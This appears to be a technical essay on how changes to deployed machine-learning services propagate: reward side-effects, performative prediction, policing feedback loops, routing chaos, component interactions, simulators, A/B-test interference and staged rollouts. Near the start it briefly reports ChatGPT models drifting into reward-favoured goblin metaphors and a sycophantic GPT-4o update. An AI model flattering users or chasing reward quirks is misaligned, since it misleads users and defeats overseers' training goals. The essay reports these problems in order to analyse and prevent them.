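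OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious problem to its source, with better evidence. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to favour answers containing such words. The metaphors then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training data. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also used these metaphors.

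### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release even when live trials look good. Of its remedies, this one addresses the April decision most directly, because testers had expressed doubts and the company gave more weight to the trial results. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early stage in which volunteers would try some new models. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected little change, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

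In September 2025 Anthropic said it had developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and had added a check for unexpected characters in the output. It also promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. Continuous tests of the model servers could catch another routing fault, but not necessarily a fault in Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests did not at first reproduce the problems of spring 2026.

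Anthropic's later measures therefore concentrate on the product. More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Automated code review will cover more of the surrounding code. Engineers will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever they change the system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality will go through a longer trial period and a staged rollout.

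The caching fault made answers worse in ways that are hard to score, but the affected sessions also stopped reusing much of their stored results. If Anthropic had released the change to a small group first and looked separately at sessions that resumed after an hour, it would probably have seen the cache's hit rate fall and found the bug within days.

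## Models that change the data they learn from: police patrols and route choice

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on ratings of ChatGPT's own answers, so the service helped produce the training data for its next version. The same happens whenever people act on a model's predictions and engineers later retrain the model on the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A new model trained on recent loans then learns from outcomes that the old model helped cause.

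This is a direct feedback loop, not a hidden one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea back almost a century, to work on economic forecasting.

### When retraining settles

Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining. If the model itself causes the change, each new version changes the data again, and it is not obvious that the process ever ends. A case with a single number shows what can happen. Suppose that a bakery predicts how many loaves it will sell and bakes that many. Full shelves attract customers, so it sells 10 loaves plus half the number it predicted. The next day it uses those sales as its new prediction:

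next prediction = 10 + e × last prediction

with e = 0.5. Starting from 10, the predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. A prediction of 20 produces sales of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the bakery has no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again.

Now suppose that a navigation app predicts the delay on a road in minutes, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. The actual delay is 10 minutes minus 1.2 times the predicted one, so e = −1.2. A prediction of about 4.5 minutes would be correct. But if the app starts at 5 and then predicts each day the delay it measured the day before, its next predictions are 4, 5.2, 3.8, 5.5 and 3.4. Each error has the opposite sign to the last one and is 20 percent larger. Because a delay cannot fall below zero, the app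 eventually alternates between predicting 0 and 10 minutes, and is wrong by 10 minutes every day.

In this formula, retraining converges if e lies between −1 and 1. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues extends the result to models with many parameters. It uses three constants. The sensitivity ε is the furthest that the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. (The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points to turn one set into the other.) The other two constants describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

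ε < γ / β

and each round shrinks the remaining distance to at most εβ/γ of what it was. A sharply curved loss holds the model in place when the data shift, and a strong response from the data pulls it away. In the bakery example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal. The condition then says that e must be smaller than 1 in size, as the arithmetic showed.

If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, and the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee convergence for neural networks, whose loss is not curved upwards everywhere. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability guarantees to a much wider range of problems, including some in which the data depend on every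 model deployed so far.

Outside influences also make convergence easier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if the model affects at most half of the data, the response can be twice as strong before the guarantee fails. If half of the drivers ignored the app, its effective e would be −0.6 instead of −1.2, and the predictions would settle. However, large outside changes can move the stable point, so the predictions may keep changing as they follow it.

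Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on 18,357 real loan records. They assumed that applicants would adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and failed to converge when they could change a lot. When the researchers updated the model in small steps instead of retraining it fully, it converged even at some settings where the theorem gave no guarantee. So failing the theorem's condition does not prove that a service is unstable. The applicants' reactions were simulated, so the test does not show how strongly people respond to an actual bank.

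### A stable model can still be a bad one

Suppose that 20 percent of a bank's borrowers would default anyway, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds another 0.2 points through higher interest rates. Retraining settles at a prediction of 25 percent, which is correct because 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 25. But a prediction of about 17 percent would lead to lower interest rates, and only about 23 percent of borrowers would default. Its average squared error would be slightly lower, even though it underestimates the risk, because outcomes are less uncertain when fewer people default. Retraining cannot find the prediction with the lower error because it always treats the latest data as fixed. This example is a version of a coin-tossing example in the paper.

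If the data respond weakly and the loss is well behaved, the stable model is close to the best one. Otherwise it can be the worst. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, once ε exceeds half of γ/β, the only stable model is the one with the highest possible loss. While ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, retraining reliably converges to that model, so an engineer who checked only that successive versions had stopped changing would miss the problem.

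### Police patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software estimates where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. The patrols discover some crimes, which go into the data for the next estimate. The software can therefore change its own data without changing how much crime there is, because it affects which crimes the police see. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn model from probability theory.

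The urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, one officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. A district with more balls gets more patrols, which then lead to more balls of its colour being added.

Even if both districts have the same crime rate, the urn does not tend towards an equal split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. Starting with more balls makes the long-run split more predictable but no more accurate. If old records put 600 red and 300 black balls into the urn, district A will very probably receive between 63 and 70 percent of patrols in the long run, although it has no more crime than B.

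Suppose that crime rates differ slightly, so that a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. Over 1,000 days with equal patrols, the officer finds about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so B then receives slightly more patrols and its lead grows. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent. By their standard, a fair allocation would give B about 52 percent, its share of the crime.

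The runaway effect can take a very long time to appear. Leaving chance aside, B's balls multiply only slightly faster than A's, so the number of A's balls would have to grow about 3.5 billion times before B's share of the patrols rose from half to 90 percent. When crime rates are nearly equal, early luck and old records therefore matter far more in practice than the runaway effect.

The effect is faster if the rates differ more or if the software forgets old data, since each new record then counts for more. The researchers simulated this with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for an earlier study. The two districts with the most past incidents had 609 and 379. They had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, so the first district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each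 day, to imitate PredPol, a commercial program that learns only from recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first district.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby, and these reports weaken the loop considerably. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60 percent of patrols, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rates in both districts.

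### Correcting the records

The proposed correction discards discovered crimes more often in districts that receive more patrols. Suppose police spend 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and find a crime on one day in ten in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. If the software ignores 90 percent of the discoveries in A and 10 percent of those in B, it keeps an average of 0.9 from each, which correctly suggests equal crime rates. Residents' reports do not need this filter, because patrols do not cause them.

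This correction changes only the software's input, so it works without access to the software's internals. Ensign and colleagues applied it to an implementation of PredPol's method in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The shares of patrols varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct value with it, though still noisily. The correction discards most of the data. In the example above, the software keeps fewer than two of the ten discoveries. The correction also needs some patrols in every district, because it cannot correct for crimes that nobody was there to find.

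A more serious objection is that the records may be wrong from the start. The correction assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much occurs in a district. If they search people more often in one district, they will find more there on every visit, and discarding records according to the number of visits will not remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in that case. An article from the American Mathematical Society quotes Lum and Isaac's remark that predictive policing "is predicting future policing, not future crime", and argues that no such adjustment can solve the basic problem of predicting from current crime reports.

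The simulations are strong evidence that the loop follows from how such software uses its data, but they provide little evidence about any real police force. They involve only two districts, assume that patrols follow the predictions, and leave out deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues point out that patrols may prevent crime, in which case officers would discover fewer crimes in a heavily patrolled district and the loop would weaken. To measure the loop's strength, researchers would need records of where officers actually went and an independent estimate of crime.

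The learned component is central to this loop, but a police chief could create the same loop without one by assigning patrols from last year's paper arrest records. Software repeats the assignment every day, and people can easily mistake its output for a measurement of crime. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) advises against automatic retraining in any high-impact use, such as credit scoring or bail decisions, however weak the feedback seems.

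### Drivers who learn which road is faster

In the urn, success attracts more patrols, whereas a fast road attracts more traffic, which slows it down. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that is predicted to be fastest and becomes congested because so many drivers follow the prediction. This feedback should balance traffic between roads, and under some conditions it does. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) works out when it fails.

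Many drivers choose between two roads each day, and the travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road. The balanced share b is the value of x at which both roads take equally long. If added traffic slows both roads equally, b is 0.5.

Each evening, drivers learn how long both roads took and adjust their chances of taking each one. They multiply the chance for each road by a factor that is smaller the longer the road took, and then rescale the two so that they add up to 1. This rule, called multiplicative weights, is common in machine learning. The next day's share is

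x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(x − b)))

where a is the total traffic times a measure of how quickly drivers learn, in suitable units. If x is above b, the first road was slower, so the share falls.

The odds of taking the first road, x/(1 − x), make the rule easier to analyse. Each day the logarithm of the odds changes by −a(x − b). Now suppose that the share is a small distance d above the balance. Near b, a change of d in the share changes the logarithm of the odds by d / (b(1 − b)). The new distance d′ therefore satisfies

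d′ / (b(1 − b)) = d / (b(1 − b)) − a × d

and multiplying by b(1 − b) gives

d′ = (1 − a × b × (1 − b)) × d

The factor in front of d plays the part of e in the bakery formula. The distance shrinks if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the balance is stable when

a × b × (1 − b) < 2

For two identical roads, b(1 − b) is 0.25 and a must be below 8. If a = 7, the factor is −0.75, so a day with slightly too much traffic on one road leads to a smaller excess on the other. If a = 10, the factor is −1.5, so each correction is 1.5 times the error it corrects.

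### What happens as traffic grows

Suppose that drivers learn at a speed that makes a equal to the number of cars in thousands. Traffic on two identical roads then settles into an even split with up to 8,000 cars. At 10,000 cars, the first road's share of traffic alternates indefinitely between about 14.5 percent one day and 85.5 percent the next, and the average journey takes about 50 percent longer than with an even split. A driver who always took the same road would avoid all of this extra time on average, because that road would be crowded only every other day. As traffic grows further, nearly all drivers take one road one day and the other the next, and the average journey approaches twice the time it would take with an even split.

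If the roads differ, the pattern becomes more complicated. In simulations with b = 0.7, as traffic increases, the flow first repeats every two days, then every four, and then stops repeating. Chotibut and colleagues prove that enough traffic always leads to chaos when b is not 0.5. Their definition of chaos requires a large set of starting points, any two of which lead to flows that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate. Other starting points may still lead to a short, regular cycle, so the proof does not show that every overloaded pair of roads is unpredictable.

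The table shows two runs of the rule with b = 0.7 and 16,000 cars, well above the limit of about 9,500 for these roads. The runs differ only in the share of drivers who take the first road on the first day.

| Day | First run, share on first road (%) | Second run, share on first road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 | 76 |
| 12 | 25 | 30 |
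| 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 14 | 79 | 68 |
| 15 | 48 | 74 |
| 16 | 97 | 61 |

The runs stay within about six percentage points of each other for almost two weeks, but by day 15 a forecast based on the first run would be useless for the second. The rule determines tomorrow's flow from today's, with no randomness. Even so, a small error in counting today's cars ruins a forecast for the week after next, and a more accurate count would only delay the failure.

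The average remains easy to predict. Over days 0 to 16, the first road carries an average of 70 percent of traffic in the first run and 69 percent in the second, almost exactly the balanced share. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average always equals b. This is because the logarithm of the odds changes each day by −a(x − b) but stays within fixed limits, so deviations above and below b must cancel out in the long run. In this example, the daily share also eventually stays between about 25 and 99.9 percent.

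In the first run, the average journey takes about a third longer than it would if the flow were steady. A traffic department that looked only at monthly totals would miss this, because it would see two well-balanced roads with equal average travel times. To notice the problem, it would have to look at the variation between days or at the total time drivers spend on the road.

### Do real systems become this unstable?

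There is little evidence from practical systems. Chotibut and colleagues cite work by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan, but it also relied on simulations. In these, 20 mobile devices used this rule and a related one to choose among three wireless networks. The devices failed to settle and did worse than with a simple greedy strategy. A later paper by the same team attributes this mainly to slow settling, which is a different problem from overcorrection.

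Theorists have added more realistic behaviour to their models. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) models learners choosing between two routes, one of which is occasionally severely disrupted. The learners adjust their choices as their sense of the risk changes. Depending on the conditions, the traffic settles, cycles or becomes chaotic. According to the paper, the model could also describe programs choosing between servers, communication channels or energy supplies. The paper shows that instability can occur even when learners are cautious about rare events, but it does not show that any existing service is unstable.

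Real drivers probably react more slowly than the theory requires for instability. With two identical roads at the limit of stability, if 60 percent of traffic takes the first road one day, only 40 percent takes it the next, so a third of the drivers on the busier road must switch overnight. Chotibut and colleagues reply that any fixed speed of learning, however slow, leads to instability if traffic is heavy enough. This is true but can be irrelevant in practice, because at the smallest learning rate they mention, 2 to the power of −100, the traffic would have to be about 10^31 in the model's units.

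Variety among drivers also helps. If half of them never change routes and are already split in the balanced proportion, only the other half react to yesterday's delays, and the limit on a doubles, from 8 to 16 for identical roads. The same happens if each driver reconsiders the route on a random half of days. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to drivers who differ from one another, so variety does not remove the instability altogether. But it can raise the limit far above the traffic a road will ever carry.

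How drivers perceive delay is also disputed. In the model, they react to the actual travel time, so more traffic means larger differences between roads and stronger reactions. Theorists more often express travel time as a fraction of the worst possible travel time. If drivers reacted to that fraction, the parameter a would no longer grow with traffic, and heavier traffic alone would not cause chaos. Chotibut and colleagues call their use of actual travel time a "non-standard assumption", but defend it on the grounds that rescaling can hide large losses. Under the usual guarantees, learners who gradually reduce their learning rate do almost as well, on average, as if they had kept to the best single road. But if losses are measured as a fraction of the worst possible traffic jam in New York, the average loss could take hundreds of years to become acceptable.

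They also doubt that people learn more and more slowly for ever. Even if they did, growing traffic could cancel the benefit. If the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days, traffic that grows in proportion to the same square root can keep the roads chaotic.

These objections are weaker for software. Thousands of programs may run the same code, receive the same measurements and update at the same moment, many times a second. A navigation app that sends most of a city's drivers along its recommended route replaces their varied habits with a single rule. Engineers also cannot assume that a language-model agent will choose as people do. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports in its title that the two respond to the same warning in opposite ways.

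An operator can use records of small fluctuations to estimate how close a service is to the limit. Suppose a day with 5 points too much traffic on one road usually leads to a day with 4 points too little. The factor is then −0.8, so a × b × (1 − b) is 1.8, and traffic could grow by only about 11 percent before the balance became unstable. An update that made the app react 11 percent faster would have the same effect, even if traffic did not grow.

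## Forecasting the effect of a change: component tests, simulators and live trials

Records of small fluctuations help an operator only if the next version of a service responds the same way as the current one. To find out what a new version will do, engineers usually test the changed part on its own, run it in a simulator, try it on some users and then release it in stages. Each method leaves out some of the connections through which a change can spread.

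### A better part can make the whole worse

In the delivery example from the background section, correcting the car model spoiled the bicycle predictions, but the team could have repaired them by retraining the bicycle model. Retraining does not always work. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes "self-defeating improvements", in which one model gets better on its own test but a second model that uses its output gets worse, even after engineers retrain the second model.

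They demonstrated this with a system for detecting cars and pedestrians, of a kind that a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph the street. The first model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. A fixed formula then converts disparities into distances:

distance = C / disparity

where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. The result is a three-dimensional map of the scene. One trained detector finds cars in this map, and another finds pedestrians.

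Wu and colleagues used two detector designs and KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. They trained the old disparity model to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. On the component's own test, which measured disparity, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors to work with the new model. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

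| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Although perfect disparities would greatly improve every detector, this partial improvement in disparities helped almost none of them. The losses for cars are only about one point, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so they may be partly due to chance. The loss of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance.

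A small example shows how the car detectors could get worse. Suppose C is 400 and the scene contains a pedestrian 10 metres away and a car 50 metres away, so their disparities are 40 and 8. The old model's disparity is wrong by 2 for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car, an average of 1.25. The new model is wrong by 1 for both, so it scores 20 percent better. But if it estimates the car's disparity as 7 instead of 8, it places the car at about 57 metres, an error of 7 metres. The old model's estimate of 7.5 gave an error of only about 3 metres. A retrained detector could learn to allow for a constant error, but not for a random one.

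The real models differed in the same way. The new model had a smaller disparity error than the old one within 20 metres (1.21 versus 1.32) but a larger one beyond 40 metres (1.20 versus 1.12), and most of the cars were relatively far away.

This does not explain the pedestrian scores, because they counted only people within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. Wu and colleagues think the detector had more trouble learning what a pedestrian looks like because its training also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When the researchers trained only on people within 20 metres, the new disparity model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. For Point-RCNN, however, the new disparity model and the restricted training together only brought the score back to about where it had started.

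### Where the error comes from

Wu and colleagues divide the avoidable error of the second, downstream model into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Suppose that even an ideal system would miss 5 percent of cars. The best possible detector would miss 8 percent given the disparities it actually receives, so the upstream error is 3 percentage points. The best detector of the chosen design would miss 10 percent, so the approximation error is 2 points. The detector that engineers actually trained misses 13 percent, so the estimation error is 3 points.

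A change to the first model can increase any of these errors. The car detectors probably did worse because of a larger upstream error, which changes to the detectors could not have removed. The pedestrian detector's loss probably came from approximation or estimation error, which engineers can reduce with a more flexible design, more training examples or, as here, better-chosen ones.

A system that combines two models can also get worse when one of them improves. Suppose that one fraud model catches 60 of every 100 fraudulent payments and another catches 70, including all 40 that the first one misses. A program that blocks a payment when either model flags it will stop all 100. Engineers then improve the first model so that it catches the same 70 as the second. Neither model catches less fraud than before, but the service now stops only 70 of every 100 fraudulent payments.

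Engineers could discover all these losses before release by retraining the downstream models and testing the whole chain. This is expensive, because hundreds or thousands of other models may depend on a widely used one. Some may belong to other companies. A team also cannot test the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described, because it does not know they exist.

### Seven changes that were safe alone

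Testing the complete system after each change is still not enough if engineers then release several changes together. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026), a preprint from September, reports a measured case. The system uses a language model that can also process images to judge whether a medical scan is authentic or a fake made with an AI image editor. Chen and Feng kept the model fixed and let the software around it change. In each of 20 rounds, the system classified 40 labelled images, and a language model reviewed the errors and proposed changes, which could be short notes about past mistakes, new instructions or small programs that measure something in the image.

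Every proposed change had to pass two tests. It could not reduce the number of correct answers on the 40 images, and it could reduce the number on 100 separate images by at most one.

In the tenth round of one configuration, the system adopted all seven changes that passed: three notes, a rewrite of the instructions and three changes to the measuring programs. Together they shifted the detector's main error from rejecting authentic scans to missing fakes. The original detector had caught 99 percent of fakes but accepted only 60 percent of authentic scans. The altered one accepted 94 to 100 percent of authentic scans but caught only 53 to 72 percent of fakes, and it did not recover in the ten remaining rounds.

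The detector's overall accuracy rose even though it missed more fakes, so anyone tracking only that figure would have seen an improvement. In the final round, it accepted 94 percent of authentic scans and caught 72 percent of fakes. It therefore missed 28 fakes in every 100, while the original detector missed one. With equal numbers of authentic and fake scans, its accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for the original.

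Changes can add up in this way when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a detector gives most fakes a suspicion score of 65 and reports any image that scores above 50. If one change lowers every score by 3, the detector still reports these fakes. After seven such changes, they score 44 and the detector misses them.

The system was about to use only one of the 128 possible combinations of the seven changes. There were far too many to test in every round, but testing that one would have required a single extra test. Chen and Feng later added such a check, which rejects the whole batch if accuracy on either authentic or fake images changes markedly. It wrongly rejected no batches in 40 rounds, so it does not seem to obstruct useful changes. This result is less informative about how reliably the check would catch another reversal.

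The original tests also stopped working after the reversal. The detector scored near zero on the 100 validation images with and without each new proposal, so no proposal could make it noticeably worse and the test approved them all. That score doesn't fit well with the detector's 83 percent on the main test set, and a fault in the testing program may have contributed. In other runs, Chen and Feng found a programming error that made every proposal pass. The same configuration finished at 69.5 percent accuracy with the error and 87 percent without it.

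One run is weak evidence of how large such effects usually are. When the researchers used different learning images to repeat the configuration that had reached 87 percent, it finished at 76.5 and 74.5 percent. The reversal is good evidence that individually approved changes can do harm together, but it does not show how often they do. The harm came from how the learned model responded to the altered text and measurements. OpenAI's separately tested changes to GPT-4o may have interacted in a similar way.

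### What a simulator left out

Engineers can use a simulator to test a complete system under many conditions without risk to users, but they have to know which conditions matter. In *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues compared simulated and real results on Puffer, a live television streaming website they built at Stanford University.

A streaming service divides each video into short chunks, which last about two seconds on Puffer, and stores every chunk in several versions that differ in size and sharpness. An algorithm chooses which version of the next chunk to send. If it repeatedly chooses versions that are too large for the connection, the viewer's downloaded video runs out and the picture freezes.

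Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users between January 2019 and February 2020. The main experiment ran for about eight months of that period and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing. Puffer randomly assigned each session to one of five algorithms, and viewers did not know which one.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time frozen | Picture quality (decibels, higher is better) |
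|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | By a simple rule based on how much video the viewer has stored | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| MPC-HM | By planning several chunks ahead, using the connection's recent speed | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| RobustMPC-HM | As MPC-HM, but more cautiously | 0.12% | 16.01 |
| Pensieve | With a neural network that learned to choose by trial and error in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | As MPC-HM, but with a neural network that predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive | 0.13% | 16.64 |

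Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, had the best picture quality and almost the fewest interruptions. Its network had learned from Puffer's own traffic. None of the other algorithms beat the simple rule BBA on both measures, although Pensieve's developers had found in earlier tests that it outperformed BBA and both MPC algorithms.

To investigate the difference, Yan and colleagues built an emulator in which the real Puffer server sent video to automated viewers over artificial connections, whose speeds followed recordings of American home broadband. In the emulator, Pensieve had the fewest interruptions and MPC-HM the best picture, but neither was true on the real internet. They also trained a copy of Fugu in the emulator and used it to serve some real viewers. It did far worse than every other algorithm, including the version of Fugu trained on real traffic.

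The connection speeds in the recordings differed markedly from those of Puffer's viewers, which may explain the result. The researchers therefore retrained Pensieve on recordings from Puffer and tested it on real viewers for a month. It improved, but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Part of this gap may arise because Pensieve tries to maximise the amount of data per second instead of the measure of picture quality in the table. It came second in data per second.

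Replaying a recording also leaves out the connection's response to the algorithm. TCP, for example, often starts slowly and speeds up during a transfer. Suppose a small chunk takes one second to arrive and a chunk four times as large takes two and a half. A simulator that replays the speed recorded for the small chunk will predict four seconds for the large one. An algorithm trained in that simulator will avoid large chunks that the real connection could have carried. Fugu's neural network avoids this mistake because it takes the size of the proposed chunk as an input.

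Real trials are also difficult, because interruptions are rare. Only 4 percent of streams had any. Even with a year of viewing time for each algorithm, a 20 percent difference in frozen time would be within the margin of error. Puffer had about 60 viewers at a time, so collecting that much data for five algorithms would take about a month. Earlier studies had claimed improvements of 3 to 25 percent, some of them based on real-world tests lasting only hours or days.

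Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day and were surprised to find no benefit over versions up to 11 months old. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) later reported that, over almost three years on Puffer, daily retraining helped slightly. Compared with a version unchanged since February 2019, it improved picture quality by 0.17 percent and reduced frozen time by 4.17 percent. A reduction of 4.17 percent would, for example, take frozen time from 0.130 to about 0.125 percent of viewing time.

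Puffer was too small to alter the traffic conditions that Fugu learned from. Yan and colleagues contrast Puffer with YouTube, which they understand to have more than 60 million streams running at once. A new algorithm deployed at that scale could change internet congestion, and a trial on a few thousand viewers would not reveal this.

### When the two groups affect each other

A live trial, often called an A/B test, gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The comparison is valid only if what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users have. Statisticians call this kind of dependence interference.

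A live trial can miss a slowdown when both groups of users share servers. Suppose that all users depend on one backend, a supporting program that can handle 100 calls a second and normally receives 85. Half of the users get a new version of the service that makes 20 percent more calls, so the backend now receives 85 × 1.1 = 93.5 calls a second. By the queueing formula in the background section, the mean time per call rises from 67 to 154 milliseconds. Everyone's calls wait in the same queue, so the trial would show no difference in time per call between the groups, even though the new version had more than doubled that time for everyone.

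Shared training data cause a less visible form of interference, which affected even the Puffer trial. Fugu learned from sessions run under any of the algorithms, so its training data would have been different if Puffer had used Fugu for everyone. The effect was probably small, since Fugu depended so little on recent data.

In a recommendation service, the effect can be large. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) simulates a test on a video platform that ranks videos by predicting whether the user will finish each one and how long they will watch. The new version gives slightly less weight to finishing, so it shows more long videos. But both versions use the same prediction models, which learn from the viewing of both groups of users, so each group's recommendations depend partly on what the other group watched.

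Suppose 60 percent of the videos shown by the new version are long, compared with 40 percent for the old one. In a trial with equal groups, 50 percent of the pooled training data concern long videos. The models therefore learn from a different mix of data than they would if everyone had the same version, whether new or old.

Si's correction gives each piece of data a weight. Suppose that each group watches 100 videos. Of the 100 long videos watched in total, 60 come from the new version, so a long video has a 0.6 chance of belonging to that group. The method divides this by the group's share of users:

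weight = chance of belonging to the group / group's share of users

A long video gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and a short one gets 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The 100 long and 100 short videos then count as 120 and 80, which restores the 60 percent share of long videos that the new version would produce alone. A second set of weights does the same for the old version. In practice, an additional model estimates the chances from the features of each video and user. The platform then trains two copies of its prediction models, one with each set of weights.

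Si compared this with three alternatives in 100 simulated trials of 1.28 million users each. The table shows the error in estimating the change in the share of short videos. A false alarm is a statistically significant difference on a standard test when both groups had the same version. It should happen in 5 percent of trials.

| Training during the trial | Average error, half of users on new version (percentage points) | Typical variation between trials (percentage points) | Average error, 20% on new version (percentage points) | False alarms |
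|---|---|---|---|---|
| On everyone's data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4% |
| None | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6% |
| On each group's data separately | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| On everyone's data, with weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 45% |

The usual live trial, in which both versions train on all users' data, gives a precise but wrong estimate, and adding users would make it more precise without correcting it. Training each version only on its own group's data removes most of the error when the groups are the same size, but it gives each model less data. When only 20 percent of users have the new version, the error with separate data is as large as with shared data.

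Weighting is the most accurate method, but its rate of false alarms makes it risky to use as it stands. Its results vary between trials about four times as much as the standard test assumes. A company could measure the true variation by running several trials in which both groups have the same version. For the other two measures Si examined, watching time and finishing rate, false alarms occurred in only 9 and 11 percent of trials. All these results come from simulations with two simple prediction models. Field studies Si reviews, which looked at other kinds of interference, found that interference could distort a result by as much as the effect being measured.

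Some companies switch all users back and forth between versions, perhaps every hour, instead of splitting them into two groups. For the overloaded backend, such a trial would show the full effect of the new version, but it would overload the service every other hour. It would also give misleading results if a queue or a trained model carried the effects of one hour into the next.

### What a small stage can reveal

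The table shows the same backend during a staged rollout. There are 85 calls a second before the release, and the new version makes 20 percent more.

| Users on the new version | Load on the backend | Mean time per call |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 67 ms |
| 1% | 85.17% | 67 ms |
| 10% | 86.7% | 75 ms |
| 25% | 89.25% | 93 ms |
| 50% | 93.5% | 154 ms |
| 75% | 97.75% | 444 ms |
| 100% | 102% | no stable value |

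When 1 percent of users have the new version, the delay rises by less than a millisecond. The backend reaches capacity at 88 percent. After full release, the queue grows by two calls a second. An hour later, 7,200 calls are waiting, and a new one takes more than a minute to reach the front. If clients retry, the failure may begin well before 88 percent and may continue after engineers withdraw the release.

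Releasing a change at night can hide the problem completely. If the backend is then running at 50 percent of capacity, a full release raises the load only to 60 percent and the mean time from 20 to 25 milliseconds. Engineers could complete every stage before morning and discover the overload at the next peak.

Yet the first stage provides enough data to predict the failure. One percent of users would normally make about 3,060 calls an hour. With the new version they make about 3,670, and chance alone would usually change the number by only about 60. An engineer who compares calls per user in the two groups will find the 20 percent increase within hours, even if some users make many calls at once. Multiplying the peak load by 1.2 gives 102 percent of capacity, so the engineer can predict the overload from the small group, though not how the system will behave during it.

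Engineers can also give the small group its own backend. If the backend has 100 identical machines, they can reserve one for the 1 percent of users who have the new version. That machine will be overloaded at the next peak while the other 99 continue normally. This does not work for parts that are hard to divide, such as a single large database or a shared cache.

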